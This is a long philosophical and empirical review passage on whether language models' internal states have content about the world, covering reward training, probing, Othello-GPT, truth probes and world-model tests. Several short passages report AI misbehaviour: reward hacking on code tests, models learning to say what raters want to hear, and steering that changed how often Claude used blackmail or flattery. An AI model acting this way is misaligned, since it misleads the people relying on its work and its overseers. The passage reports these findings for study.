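A defender can say that the model now misrepresents Baghdad, and that inaccurate content is still content. The raters are presumably right most of the time, so tracking the truth explains most of the rewards. But the raters' beliefs also explain the rewards they give when they are wrong. No one's beliefs play this role in the frog's history, since a pellet won't feed a frog whatever anyone thinks of it. A closer comparison would be a short-sighted keeper who can't tell flies from raisins and feeds a frog whenever he thinks it has snapped at a fly. After many generations of frogs bred this way, it would be odd to insist that the frog's state means there is a fly and not a raisin.

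*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* similarly concludes that states in pretrained models represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning (the further training described here) redirects them towards human beliefs rather than the world. If the claim about fine-tuning is right, a fine-tuned model's states represent something beyond text, because people's beliefs are not text. Arguably they represent Baghdad too, just as a pollster recording what voters think of a candidate is also thinking about the candidate. An opponent who denies even this would have to say that the states represent only which answers win approval.

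One could also appeal to the intentions of the company that hired the raters. It wanted true answers and would have corrected the labels if it had noticed the mistake. If its intentions fix the function of the model's states, then the function is accuracy, and the Euphrates case is a fault in the training. But this makes the model's content depend on what people want from it, and the original problem was to find content that doesn't depend on people's interpretations. A maker's purposes are perhaps less troubling than a reader's interpretations, since they are part of the system's causal history, but appealing to them is a different argument from the one about training.

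Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, objects to relying on raters. He argues that teleosemantics became credible as an account of animals, which evolution selected for feeding and fleeing. Training instead selects models for adequate language, and they get their connection to the world from the people who rate them. In his view, a child is connected to cats by encountering them before she learns the word, and language coordinates with this experience. He infers that no test conducted in language could distinguish real grounding from a sufficiently strong mastery of language.

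A reward that depends on someone's opinion doesn't by itself rule out content, however. A handler who has hidden drugs may reward a sniffer dog according to where he believes they are, but the dog's states are presumably about the smell of the drug. Clever Hans, a horse famous in Berlin in the early 1900s, was rewarded in much the same way for tapping out the answers to sums. He was responding to slight movements by people who knew the answer, and failed when he couldn't see any of them. The two animals learned to use different features. A trainer can find out which feature an animal uses by separating them, for example with a packet whose location the handler doesn't know. Cojocariu could reply that the dog has at least smelled the drug. That is true, but the objection is then about direct contact, which was Harnad's concern, rather than selection.

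A similar separation is possible in a model, at least in principle. After the training on rivers, it might still have a state that links Baghdad to the Tigris but have also learned to say what raters want to hear. Or the training might have destroyed that state. Its answers could be the same either way, so someone would have to examine its activations to find out which had happened.

### Rewards from running code and checking proofs

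Developers also reward models for programs that pass tests and for proofs that a checking program accepts. These rewards don't depend on a rater's opinion of the particular answer, so a program that crashes fails the test even if raters would have liked it.

This helps, but tests can contain people's mistakes too. If a programmer writing a test for a calendar program wrongly believes that 1900 was a leap year, training will reward programs that make the same mistake. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes passing tests as a proxy for working code, just as user ratings are a proxy for helpful conversation. Models learn strategies that score well on such proxies without doing what developers intended. A state selected this way may have the function of tracking what the tests check for, which can differ from whether the program works.

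The larger limitation is the subject matter of these rewards. A proof checker confirms that strings of symbols follow one another according to rules, which is similar to looking things up in the Chinese dictionary. Numbers also don't cause anything, so it's unclear how a state could carry causal information about them. Running a program, however, is an event outside the model's own text, and states selected for predicting it are plausibly about what the computer will do. Neither kind of reward selects for information about Baghdad unless the task involves the city. A reward for booking a flight there would select for such information if it depended on whether the passenger landed in Baghdad.

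### Prediction alone

The fifth step doesn't require raters or tests. People can describe one situation in many ways, so a model with limited capacity does better to represent the situation and the wording separately than to memorise every sentence. For example, if newspapers can report 100 match results in 50 wordings each, a model would have to memorise 5,000 sentences, but could learn the results and wordings separately as 150 items. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training on prediction therefore pushes a model towards states that track the causes behind the text. They expect this to work only in limited domains. Their main example is a model trained on records of the board game Othello, which has states that track where the pieces are and affect the moves it predicts.

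Strictly, training pushes a model to represent whatever best predicts the text. If every reporter gets a score wrong, the reported score predicts the text better than the real one. Board games avoid this difficulty because a record of legal moves contains no such errors, but it's also less clear in these cases that the model has represented anything beyond the text. The position on the board follows from the list of moves by fixed rules, so one can also describe it as a complicated property of the list. By contrast, no collection of sentences determines which river Baghdad is on.

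They also suggest that a model can acquire such functions temporarily from a prompt. When a prompt contains several worked examples of a task, which may concern the world, the model seems to do something like learning as it processes them. This is the most speculative part of their case, because no feedback on the model's own answer favours one pattern of activations over another.

In *Can Structural Correspondences Ground Real World Representational Content in Large Language Models?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams considers whether a model's states could represent the world by matching its structure. As in Shea's theory, the match would have to explain the model's success at some task. But a system confined to text appears to have only textual tasks, and a match with text might explain success at those. Williams regards this as a challenge to overcome, not a refutation.

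The explanation for a model's success depends on how we describe its task. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to walk from the station to the hospital. If the chatbot's task is to produce a likely reply, it succeeds because its directions resemble other people's. If the task is to get the person to the hospital, it succeeds because its directions match the actual streets, since a plausible route down a street that doesn't exist would fail. Training that depended on whether people arrived would be a reason to prefer the second description. Pretraining gives much less reason to prefer it, although people who knew the streets often wrote the directions in the training text.

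Even where training selects for states that track the world, those states may not track things people have words for. Coelho Mollo and Millière take seriously the possibility that a model's content is partly or wholly alien, because prediction and reward may favour features that don't match human concepts. A model might have no state about Baghdad itself, only states about features that Baghdad shares with other places and that help with prediction.

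### Images and bodies

On this account, whether a model's states are about the world depends on its training history, not on the type of input. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. They consider CLIP, a system that learns from images paired with text, a poor candidate for content about the world, because its training doesn't give its states functions that involve the world. In SayCan, a robot system, a language model breaks a spoken instruction into simple steps, and other software moves the robot. The language model received no further training on whether the robot succeeded, so the robot's body added nothing to what the model's states were about. In later systems such as Google's RT-2 and Gemini Robotics, training connects images and language with the robot's actions. Some of the states then persist because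 they help the robot bring about a physical result, which a person's false belief about the world can't produce.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's verdict on CLIP fits awkwardly with their view of prediction. If predicting moves can select for states that track a board, then matching thousands of photographs of dogs with captions about dogs might select for states that track dogs, because an efficient way to match them is to represent what the photograph and the caption have in common. They could reply that the game, unlike photographs, has strict rules, but this makes CLIP an uncertain case rather than a clear failure.

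### Simple controllers

Wojciech Kryszak raised another worry in a comment on a blog post by Coelho Mollo and Millière. He asked how their account distinguishes a language model from a PID controller, a simple device that keeps something like the temperature of an oven at a target value. The controller computes the error e, which is the target minus the sensor's reading, and sets the heater's power to

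u = K₁e + K₂∫e dt + K₃(de/dt)

The power depends on the present error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. Engineers may try different values of the three constants and keep those that hold the oven steady. The controller's value for the error, e, carries information about the oven, the controller uses that information, and the engineers kept the design because using it works, so both conditions seem to hold. The selection depends on the real temperature rather than on a rater's beliefs about it, which in that respect gives the controller a better claim than a chatbot to having content about the world.

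Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that the oven controller has content, since they don't think content requires a mind. This wouldn't harm their argument, but if such a simple system can have content, showing that a language model has it would do little to show that the model has thoughts. Alternatively, they could add Dretske's condition that a system have several routes to the same thing. A controller with one sensor has only one route to the oven's temperature, whereas a language model can arrive at the same fact from an English sentence, an Arabic one or a table. But the distinction between the two systems would then depend on a condition that isn't part of their account.

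A better reply uses their standard that any theory of content in neural networks should help predict what happens when someone edits the system's states. The equation already predicts everything the oven's controller will do, so saying that e is about the oven adds nothing. But nobody can work out by hand what a large network will do from its billions of weights. If describing one of its states as being about Baghdad correctly predicts the effects of changing that state, the description is useful, unlike the one of e. The case for content therefore depends partly on experiments.

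### What a model's words refer to

Another argument starts from words instead of internal states. The philosopher Saul Kripke observed that people may believe only one thing about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, that he discovered certain axioms of arithmetic, which Richard Dedekind had in fact discovered earlier. When these people credit "Peano" with the axioms, they still refer to Peano and say something false about him. They don't need to know anything that singles him out, because they picked up the name through a chain of speakers that leads back to him.

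Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* that the text a model is trained on has a history connecting its names to people and places, and that this may be enough for the model's own words to refer. A trail that ants happened to leave in the shape of the word "Baghdad" would have no such history. In *Large Language Models and Linguistic Intentionality*, Grindrod says he thinks it is a mistake to test models only against theories of mental content, because words get their meaning from an existing language that a new user can rely on. He draws on Gareth Evans's account of naming, in which some speakers who know a person or place establish the use of its name and others just take it up. He concludes that a model's output can plausibly have meaning even if the model fails the conditions for mental content.

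Hattiangadi and Schoubye reach the opposite conclusion, because they think models lack the intentions that literal meaning requires. They reject the reply that a model could defer to the language community instead. They accept that people can gain knowledge from these outputs, but on their view this is compatible with the outputs being meaningless. People also learn from tree rings, which don't mean anything in the way a sentence does.

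The disagreement turns largely on what it takes to join a naming practice. Kripke thought that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for whatever earlier speakers used it for. If she gives the name "Napoleon" to her pet aardvark, she no longer refers to the emperor when she calls it. If joining a practice always requires such an intention, a model's words refer only if the model has intentions, which depends on whether it has mental states at all. If it is enough to learn a name from other people and keep using it as they do, Mandelkern and Linzen have the better case. Recorded station announcements seem to support them, since a recording can refer to Baghdad when nobody is speaking. But a person made the recording, presumably with the usual intentions, whereas a model often produces sentences that nobody has written before.

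Neither result would settle what a model's internal states are about. The loudspeaker at the station has no states about Baghdad, and a rat's brain tracks a maze without any intentions about words. The two debates meet at the fourth step of the argument, where Coelho Mollo and Millière move from internal states to outputs. They hold that an output is meaningful if states with content help to cause it. But a thought about an old friend can make someone blush, and the blush doesn't refer to the friend. So a reader who accepts that the model's internal states have content would still need a further reason to accept that its sentences are meaningful.

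## Experiments that look for the world inside models

Since 2022, researchers have tested many claims about what a network's internal states represent. Most of the experiments use small networks that learn board games, because the experimenters then know everything about the network's "world". A few use the models behind commercial chatbots.

### Reading and editing activations

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations carry information about which country a city is in. She runs thousands of city names through the model and records the activation vector x that each one produces at some layer. She then trains a probe on most of these vectors, with the right countries as labels, and tests it on the cities she kept back. The simplest kind, a linear probe, learns one list of weights w for each country and turns the weighted sums into probabilities:

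P(country k) = exp(wₖ · x) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · x)

The model doesn't change during any of this. If the probe does well on new cities, the activations contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

If a probe can extract information from a model's internal activity, that doesn't show that the model uses the information. It may be a by-product that plays no part in producing the model's output. The probe may also compute the information itself. A powerful enough probe could learn to work out a chess position from a bare list of moves, but that wouldn't mean the list contains a picture of the board. Researchers therefore tend to prefer simple probes, and they run the same probe on a network with random weights for comparison.

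To find out whether the model uses the information, the researcher has to interfere. The weights for a country point in some direction in the space of activations, so she can push an activation that way and let the model carry on from there:

x′ = x + αwₖ

Here α sets the strength of the push. If a researcher pushes towards Egypt while the model processes "Baghdad", and the model then predicts that people there pay in Egyptian pounds, the direction has the role its label suggests. If the output turns to gibberish, she has learned only that the push disrupted the model.

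In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) proposes that a state represents something if it meets four conditions: the state carries information about the thing, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables reliable behaviour related to the thing, and the state helps cause that behaviour. A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets, but someone who uses it only to soak up spilled milk isn't exploiting that information. Probes test the first condition, and interventions are the main test of the others.

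The two techniques also correspond to different theories of content. Goldstein and Levinstein link probes to Dretske's informational theory and interventions to Fodor's requirement that a representation have causal effects, and they think language models do well on both. But a state about text could also pass both tests. Yetman says he is neutral on whether models represent features of text or of the wider world.

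### Othello-GPT

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. One move can therefore change many squares, but a written record of the game lists only the square where the new disc was placed. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small eight-layer transformer on such records. Each move was a token, such as "F5", and the input did not specify that F5 is next to F6 or that there is a board at all.

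Training on 20 million games of random legal moves cut the share of the network's top predictions that were illegal from 93.29% to 0.01%. The network hadn't memorised the games. When Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible openings, its error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. A probe with one hidden layer was wrong on 1.7% of squares at the best layer. The same kind of probe was wrong on about 25% when they applied it to an untrained network, which scrambles the moves but still preserves some information about them. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares, so Li and colleagues concluded that the network encoded the board in a nonlinear way.

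This raised the suspicion that the probe itself was computing part of the board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed that suspicion by labelling each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. Linear probes then classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly.

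The results differ because a linear probe can add up its inputs but not multiply them. Suppose one number is +1 for a disc of the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and a second is +1 when it is black's turn and −1 when it is white's. A disc is black exactly when the product of the two numbers is +1, so a linear probe fails on colours even if both numbers are among its inputs. The first researchers had looked for colours, while the network used a simple code for whether each disc belonged to the player to move.

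Both teams also edited the network's activations so that a probe's reading of one square changed. They then compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the edited board. An error here is a legal move missing from the network's top predictions or an illegal move among them.

| Edit | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with it |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: change a disc, giving a board that legal play can reach | 2.68 | 0.12 |
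| Li and colleagues: change a disc, giving a board that legal play can't reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues: change a disc by adding a vector | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues: erase a disc by adding a vector | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The results of these experiments fit several theories of content. The model's internal states carry information about the board, they cause its predictions, and the relations among them match the relations among the squares. The experiments don't settle whether these states are about a board or about the list of moves that determines it.

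The second row of the table gives some support to the view that the network's states describe the board. No legal list of moves produces these positions, so someone who thinks the states describe the list has to say that the edited states describe a list that couldn't exist. Yet the network still predicts the moves that would be legal on such a board. An opponent can reply that each square has its own state, which records some complicated fact about the moves so far, and that the edit combines these facts in a new way. That is possible, but it is a clumsier description that makes the same predictions. For the random games, the "world" was only a variable in the program that generated them, so the experiment can't show that a network has states about physical things.

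Nanda and colleagues found a different kind of limit. From about the middle of the game, the network sometimes computed the right moves at an earlier layer than the one where the whole board could be decoded. It may use shortcuts when the board is nearly full, though editing its internal representation of the board still changed its predictions late in the game.

Later studies have repeated and extended the result. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them learned the board's layout. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a two-step procedure in which the network updates its representation of the board and then uses it to find legal moves.

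*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) is more useful for the question of content. Chawla and her colleagues trained networks on pairs of games with different rules. In one variant, for example, a move turns over only the two outermost discs of a trapped line, so the same opening moves can lead to different boards. Probes for one game could edit the network's representation of the other game's board nearly as well as the other game's own probes. The researchers also found a mechanism in the middle layers that carries information about which game is in progress. By steering it, they could change which rules the network applied to an ambiguous opening.

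In another pair, the games had the same rules but the tokens for the squares were scrambled. The directions for the two boards looked unrelated, with a similarity of about 0.03 on a scale where 1 means identical. After a single rotation the similarity was 0.98, while random directions treated the same way reached only about 0.68. So the states don't depend on particular tokens, but they could still be about a pattern that the two sets of records share, because scrambling the tokens leaves that pattern intact.

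The newest experiments test whether models represent rules as well as positions. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that linear probes could separate legal moves from illegal ones and distinguish three ways of breaking the rules, such as playing on an occupied square. They leave it to future work to show that the directions these probes found have any causal effect. Depending on their training, Othello networks can also learn a patchwork of shortcuts instead of a coherent game, which affects whether they meet the demand for an accurate world model.

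The computer scientist Andrew Ng took the Othello work to support the view that language models build world models. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that the network acquired a representation of the board and uses it in prediction, but denies that this is evidence of an ability to discover new rules. That seems right, because training produced the representation and the finished network may have no way to produce another.

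### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for an actual map of the world. They ran the names of 39,585 places through Llama-2, a family of models from Meta, and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the activation at the end of each name. They did the same for dates, such as the years in which 37,539 historical figures died. They scored the probes with

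R² = 1 − Σ(true − predicted)² / Σ(true − average)²

which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always guesses the average. In the largest model, R² was 0.91 for places around the world and 0.84 for years of death, but only 0.36 for places within New York City.

The map could have come from the probe. If the model had only a separate feature for each country, the probe could learn coordinates for each country and put Baghdad in the middle of Iraq. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries out of the probe's training data. On their measure, where 0.5 is chance, the average error rose from 0.07 to 0.16. The probe tended to put places from a left-out country in roughly the right direction but at the wrong distance. They called this weak evidence that the map came from the model.

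They also said clearly that reading coordinates from a model doesn't show that the model uses them. Their evidence of use comes mainly from single neurons. In one test, they fixed the value of a neuron that correlates with release dates, and the model changed the decade it gave for a famous song, film or book. This was an intervention, but it was small and concerned dates rather than places.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, ran a control that the original study lacked. He trained the same kind of probe on static word vectors, an older type of representation that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, computed from the words that tend to occur near it. No network processes the name in context. He also used vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, which have the advantage that each article is already about one particular Springfield or Alexander.

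| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error | R², year of death | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Static article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B, a small language model | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

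The language models do better, especially on distance, but a high R² is less impressive than it looked, because someone who knew only each place's country and always guessed that country's average position would score 0.96 or more. Within countries, even Llama-2-7B orders places poorly. When Barenholtz kept whole continents out of the probe's training, every representation did worse than a constant guess. He also examined which words accounted for the signal, and found that names of places further east had vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "organising", while names further west were closer to American universities.

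*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) explains how such a map can arise. How often two place names occur together depends mostly on the distance between the places. In word vectors, this pattern is enough to produce a curved map from which a linear probe can recover coordinates. The paper's predictions also hold in larger models.

These results undermine the inference from a successful probe to something beyond the statistics of text, but they don't show that the states are about text. People mention Baghdad and Basra together partly because the two cities are in the same country, so the statistics carry information about geography to the model, much as light carries information about a tree to the eye. The results are therefore compatible with the states being about text or about places. On an informational theory, even the static vectors carry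 information about Baghdad's position, but they perform no computation with it. Evidence that the language model uses the coordinates to work something out would make the case for the language model stronger, but for places that evidence is still thin. The largest model Barenholtz tested was also only Llama-2-7B, and far bigger ones may behave differently.

### Colours, directions and hidden causes

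Some experiments test whether the relations among a model's states match relations in the world, as structural theories require. In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2022), Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick prompted models with examples that paired words with symbolic descriptions of a simple world. A colour word went with its red, green and blue values, and a direction word went with a grid with something on one side. The largest model, GPT-3, could often extend the pairing to words missing from the examples. It could also do this when Patel and Pavlick rotated the whole space, but it did much worse when they paired words and codes at random. So it was relying on how the concepts relate to one another.

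Goldstein and Levinstein take such work as evidence that models meet the structural condition. The experiment does provide evidence of structure, though it examined answers rather than activations. In 2021, Abdou and colleagues reported that activations in BERT, an older language model, partly match a standard three-dimensional colour space. Neither study rules out text as the source of the structure, because people write about orange in ways that place it between red and yellow. A model could learn where orange belongs among colour words without having any state about how things look.

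Shai and colleagues (2024) studied a more abstract case. They used a simple random process that is always in one of three hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. An observer who sees only the symbols can keep a probability b for each hidden state and update it by Bayes' rule:

new b(j) ∝ Σᵢ b(i) × P(the process emits the symbol and moves to j, given that it is in i)

The three probabilities add up to 1, so each set can be plotted as a point in a triangle. For this process, the points an observer can reach form a fractal pattern. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on the symbols alone, applied a linear probe to its activations and recovered the same pattern. For another process, the activations also differed between situations that call for the same next-step prediction but different later ones.

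These probabilities are called a "belief state", a technical term that doesn't imply that the network believes anything. The result supports informational and structural theories, since the activations track something that never appears in the training text. However, the probabilities are also exactly the summary of past symbols that an ideal predictor of future symbols needs. In such a process, tracking the hidden cause and summarising the text are equivalent, so we couldn't tell which one the network is doing even from a perfect result.

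### Features and circuits in Claude

A probe finds only what a researcher thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to get around this. They are small networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of directions from a large learned dictionary:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and penalises the use of many directions, so almost all of the numbers f are zero for any input. The directions whose numbers are not zero are the input's features. Researchers label a feature, for example as "Texas", by looking at the texts on which it is active.

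The labels given to a sparse autoencoder's features are people's guesses, and the method can miss features that are there. In 2024 Huben and colleagues reported that sparse autoencoders found only 9 of 180 features describing the board in Othello-GPT. Cao and colleagues got a modest improvement from sparse autoencoders in the experiments on rule-breaking. Their detector, which measures how far the activations shift from one move to the next, ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one 68% of the time with ordinary activations and 75% with the best autoencoder.

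Circuit tracing also follows how features affect one another between the input and the output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. They prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

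This is better evidence that a model uses its internal states than anything in the studies of coordinates. The model didn't simply retrieve a stock answer, because changing the middle step had the effect expected from its label. The result fits theories on which a state's content depends on its role in producing behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues also found features that were active for the same concept in several languages, which makes it hard to say that those features are about particular words. They could still stand for what people tend to write about Texas, in any language. The answer "Sacramento" would be expected whether the features for California stood for the state or for what people write about it.

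In another experiment, the model was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before it wrote the second line, features for "rabbit" were active. When the researchers suppressed them, it wrote a different line ending in "habit". People often cite this as evidence of planning, and it does show that a state about something several words ahead can shape the words leading up to it. But the state is most naturally understood as being about the word "rabbit" rather than the animal, since the word was there to rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

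More recent work on a larger model also raises the question of whether a model uses the information that can be read from it. Barenholtz reports that Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that predict which emotion a character in a story is feeling, even if the story never names it. Steering the model along these directions changed how often it used blackmail or flattery. Barenholtz used static word vectors to classify similar stories by emotion, with twelve emotions to choose from, and got 41% to 51% right, compared with about 8% for guessing. Much of the decoding may therefore depend on vocabulary. He notes that his control can't account for the effects of steering, because word vectors have no behaviour to steer.

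### When text and fact diverge

To test whether a model's state is about Baghdad or about what people write of Baghdad, an experimenter can look for cases where the usual wording conflicts with the facts, and check which the state matches. The evidence can't be extra information about the city, because a text-only model learns everything about Baghdad through text.

Barenholtz suggests testing items whose real place or date differs from what their names and surrounding words would suggest. One example is Bagdad, a town in Arizona. If a probe places it in Iraq, the activation reflects the name. If the probe places it in Arizona, the model has used more than the name, but perhaps only the other words in articles about the town. A harder test would use an item whose place or date most texts get wrong.

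Suppose nine newspapers copy their ferry news from one agency, which is right 70% of the time. Two harbour logs are independent of the agency and of each other, and each is right 90% of the time. One morning both logs have the ferry running and all nine newspapers have it cancelled. If the ferry runs on half of all days, the probability that it is running is

(0.9² × 0.3) / (0.9² × 0.3 + 0.1² × 0.7) = 0.243 / 0.250 ≈ 0.97

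A state that tracks the most common wording will be in its "cancelled" position, because nine of the eleven texts use that wording, while a state that tracks the ferry itself will be in its "running" position. Researchers could simulate such a world, train a model on the reports, and probe it on mornings like this one. They could then edit the state and see whether the model's predictions about stranded passengers and missed connections change.

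An opponent could still say the state represents a weighted vote among the texts. Garson's reply about the kangaroo rat applies here too, as long as the logs get more weight because they are better guides to the ferry. Tracking both the ferry and the newspapers' individual habits also helps a model learn to predict all the reports, so a probe might well find a state for each.

Passing this test would be stronger evidence that the state is about the ferry than failing it would be that the state is not. If the state followed the newspapers, it might be about the newspapers, or it might be about the ferry and mistaken, just as a passenger who trusts the nine newspapers has a false belief about the ferry.

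### Truth probes

The closest existing experiments train probes to separate true statements from false ones. They test a general version of the same question, because a statement can be true without being the sort of thing people write.

| | People often write it | People rarely write it |
|---|---|---|
| True | Baghdad is the capital of Iraq | Baghdad is not the capital of Peru |
| False | People use only ten per cent of their brains | Baghdad is the capital of Peru |

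A probe trained only on the top left and bottom right boxes of this table could learn to detect either truth or familiarity. The two differ in the other boxes. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark used negated sentences, among other tests, to separate them. Models give a low probability to many true sentences containing phrases like "not the capital of Peru". Marks and Tegmark found that probes trained to detect likely text were poor at detecting truth, and that pushing activations along a truth direction could make a model treat false statements as true. These results support both the informational and the causal theories, and count against the simplest text reading, on which the state reflects only how probable the words are.

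Truth probes can easily fail on kinds of statements they weren't trained on, though. Earlier researchers, including Levinstein, had found that probes trained on plain statements failed on negated ones. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) finds that this failure depends on which layer of the model is probed. A probe trained on simple factual statements was almost perfect on statements of that kind from the fourth layer onwards. But between the fourth and tenth layers, it got negated versions almost exactly backwards, ranking true statements below false ones. In the middle layers, it did well on both kinds.

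In early layers, the probe gets negated sentences consistently wrong, whereas a probe picking up noise would score near chance. It is probably detecting whether the words belong together. "Baghdad" and "Iraq" do, so it marks "Baghdad is not in Iraq" as true. The middle layers seem to combine the "not" with the rest, and the activations there reflect the meaning of the whole sentence.

Probes handle negation better in larger models. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested whether probes carried over from plain to negated statements on six topics. They did so on four topics in Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in the post-trained version of the 70B model. The paper treats the link between this result and model capability as a correlation that needs more study. If the link holds, some of the early failures may have been due to the small models used rather than the method.

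Truth probes carry over less well to different kinds of task. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained probes to detect correct answers on several sets of questions, using three models of roughly four to eight billion weights. A probe trained on one set generally failed on another, and the directions for different tasks were often nearly at right angles, so these models don't appear to have a single state for truth. This doesn't contradict the results on negation, which concern single statements and are strongest in a much larger model. But those results don't show that probes on a 70B model would carry over between tasks.

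Asking only for "true" or "false" is also a problem, because some statements, such as those about an invented city, are arguably neither. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that probes with two possible answers often put such statements confidently in one category or the other, and that probes with a third answer did substantially better. A two-way probe may therefore be detecting something that only correlates with truth in the examples researchers chose.

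Popular myths are the most important test cases for the world reading, and the hardest to find. A researcher needs to know that a claim is false before she can use it, and by then there are usually articles debunking it, which are probably in the model's training data. A probe that marks the claim about brains as false may be tracking the facts about brains or just what those articles say.

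## From separate contents to a coherent world model

A language model could have states about Baghdad and still lack a good world model of the city, one it can use for many tasks, update when something changes, and act on. *AI and World Models* (Worden 2026) quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who defines world models as "persistent, stable, updatable (and ideally up-to-date) internal representations" of the things in some part of the world.

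Doing one task accurately isn't enough to show a coherent world model either. Worden describes a program that multiplies by looking up answers in an enormous table of unknown origin. If it gets 120 test questions right, we still know very little about its other answers. The table could have the right answer for 12 × 13 and a wrong one for 13 × 12, because nothing connects the two entries. To find out how far a language model's knowledge resembles this table, researchers have to test whether its answers are consistent with each other as well as whether each one is correct.

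### Two routes to the same corner

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, devised such a test for worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, such as a board game or a street map. It is based on the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a result about formal languages. If two histories lead to the same state, exactly the same sequences of moves can follow both, but if they lead to states that really differ, some sequence can follow only one of the histories.

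A hypothetical town has four streets running north, labelled A to D from west to east, and three running east, labelled 1 to 3 from south to north. A taxi starts at the south-west corner, A1.

| Turns so far | Junction | Possible next turns | Can it go east twice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| north, east | B2 | all four | yes |
| east, north | B2 | all four | yes |
| east, east, north | C2 | all four | no |

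A model that has learned the map should allow the same journeys after "north, east" as after "east, north", since both lead the taxi to B2. If it allows a turn after only one of them, it is treating one junction as two, which Vafa and colleagues call a compression error. The model should also treat B2 and C2 differently. All four turns are possible at both, so checking only the next turn can't show whether it does. The difference appears only if the taxi goes east twice, which would take it out of the town from C2 but not from B2. A model that fails to distinguish the two junctions makes a distinction error.

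To score distinction, Vafa and colleagues look at the shortest sequences of turns that are possible from one junction and not from another. These are the real differences between the junctions, and the model is scored on two fractions:

recall = real differences that the model also draws / all real differences

precision = differences the model draws that are real / all differences it draws

When two routes lead to the same junction, there are no real differences, so the model scores 1 for compression if it draws no distinctions and 0 if it draws any.

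Earlier tests mostly checked whether a model's next move was legal. Vafa and colleagues prove that a model that predicts next moves perfectly has recovered the whole structure, but one that predicts them nearly perfectly may have recovered almost none of it. In their example, players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it has no information about the board.

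### Good directions from an incoherent map

Vafa and colleagues then trained transformers on taxi journeys in Manhattan, using a street map with 4,580 junctions. Each training sequence gave a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "east". Some models learned from the shortest routes, some from the shortest routes under varied traffic, and some from random drives.

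| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe finds the junction | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, varied traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The model trained on shortest routes does very well by the usual standards. It found the true shortest route 97% of the time for pairs of places it had not seen together, and a probe could usually read the taxi's position from its activations. But it rarely treated two routes to the same junction alike. So a successful probe can show that a model has information about the taxi's position without showing that it has a coherent map.

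The weakness mattered when Vafa and colleagues introduced detours by replacing some of the model's turns with random legal ones. Without detours, 99% of the model's journeys were valid. This fell to 69% when each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced, and to 8% when the chance was 10%. The training routes averaged about 38 turns, so at the 1% level roughly 68% of journeys would have had no detour (0.99³⁸ ≈ 0.68). That nearly matches the 69% that were valid, so a single detour was apparently enough to make a journey invalid in most cases.

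One could object that this model was trained only on taxis' best routes, so it didn't need to learn the other streets. The model trained on random drives supports this, since 97% of its journeys were still valid when half its turns were replaced. But it failed the compression test half the time. When Vafa and colleagues tried to reconstruct a street map from its directions, they got streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. To check whether a few slips could explain this, they added errors at the same rate to directions from the real map. The map reconstructed from those directions was much closer to the real one.

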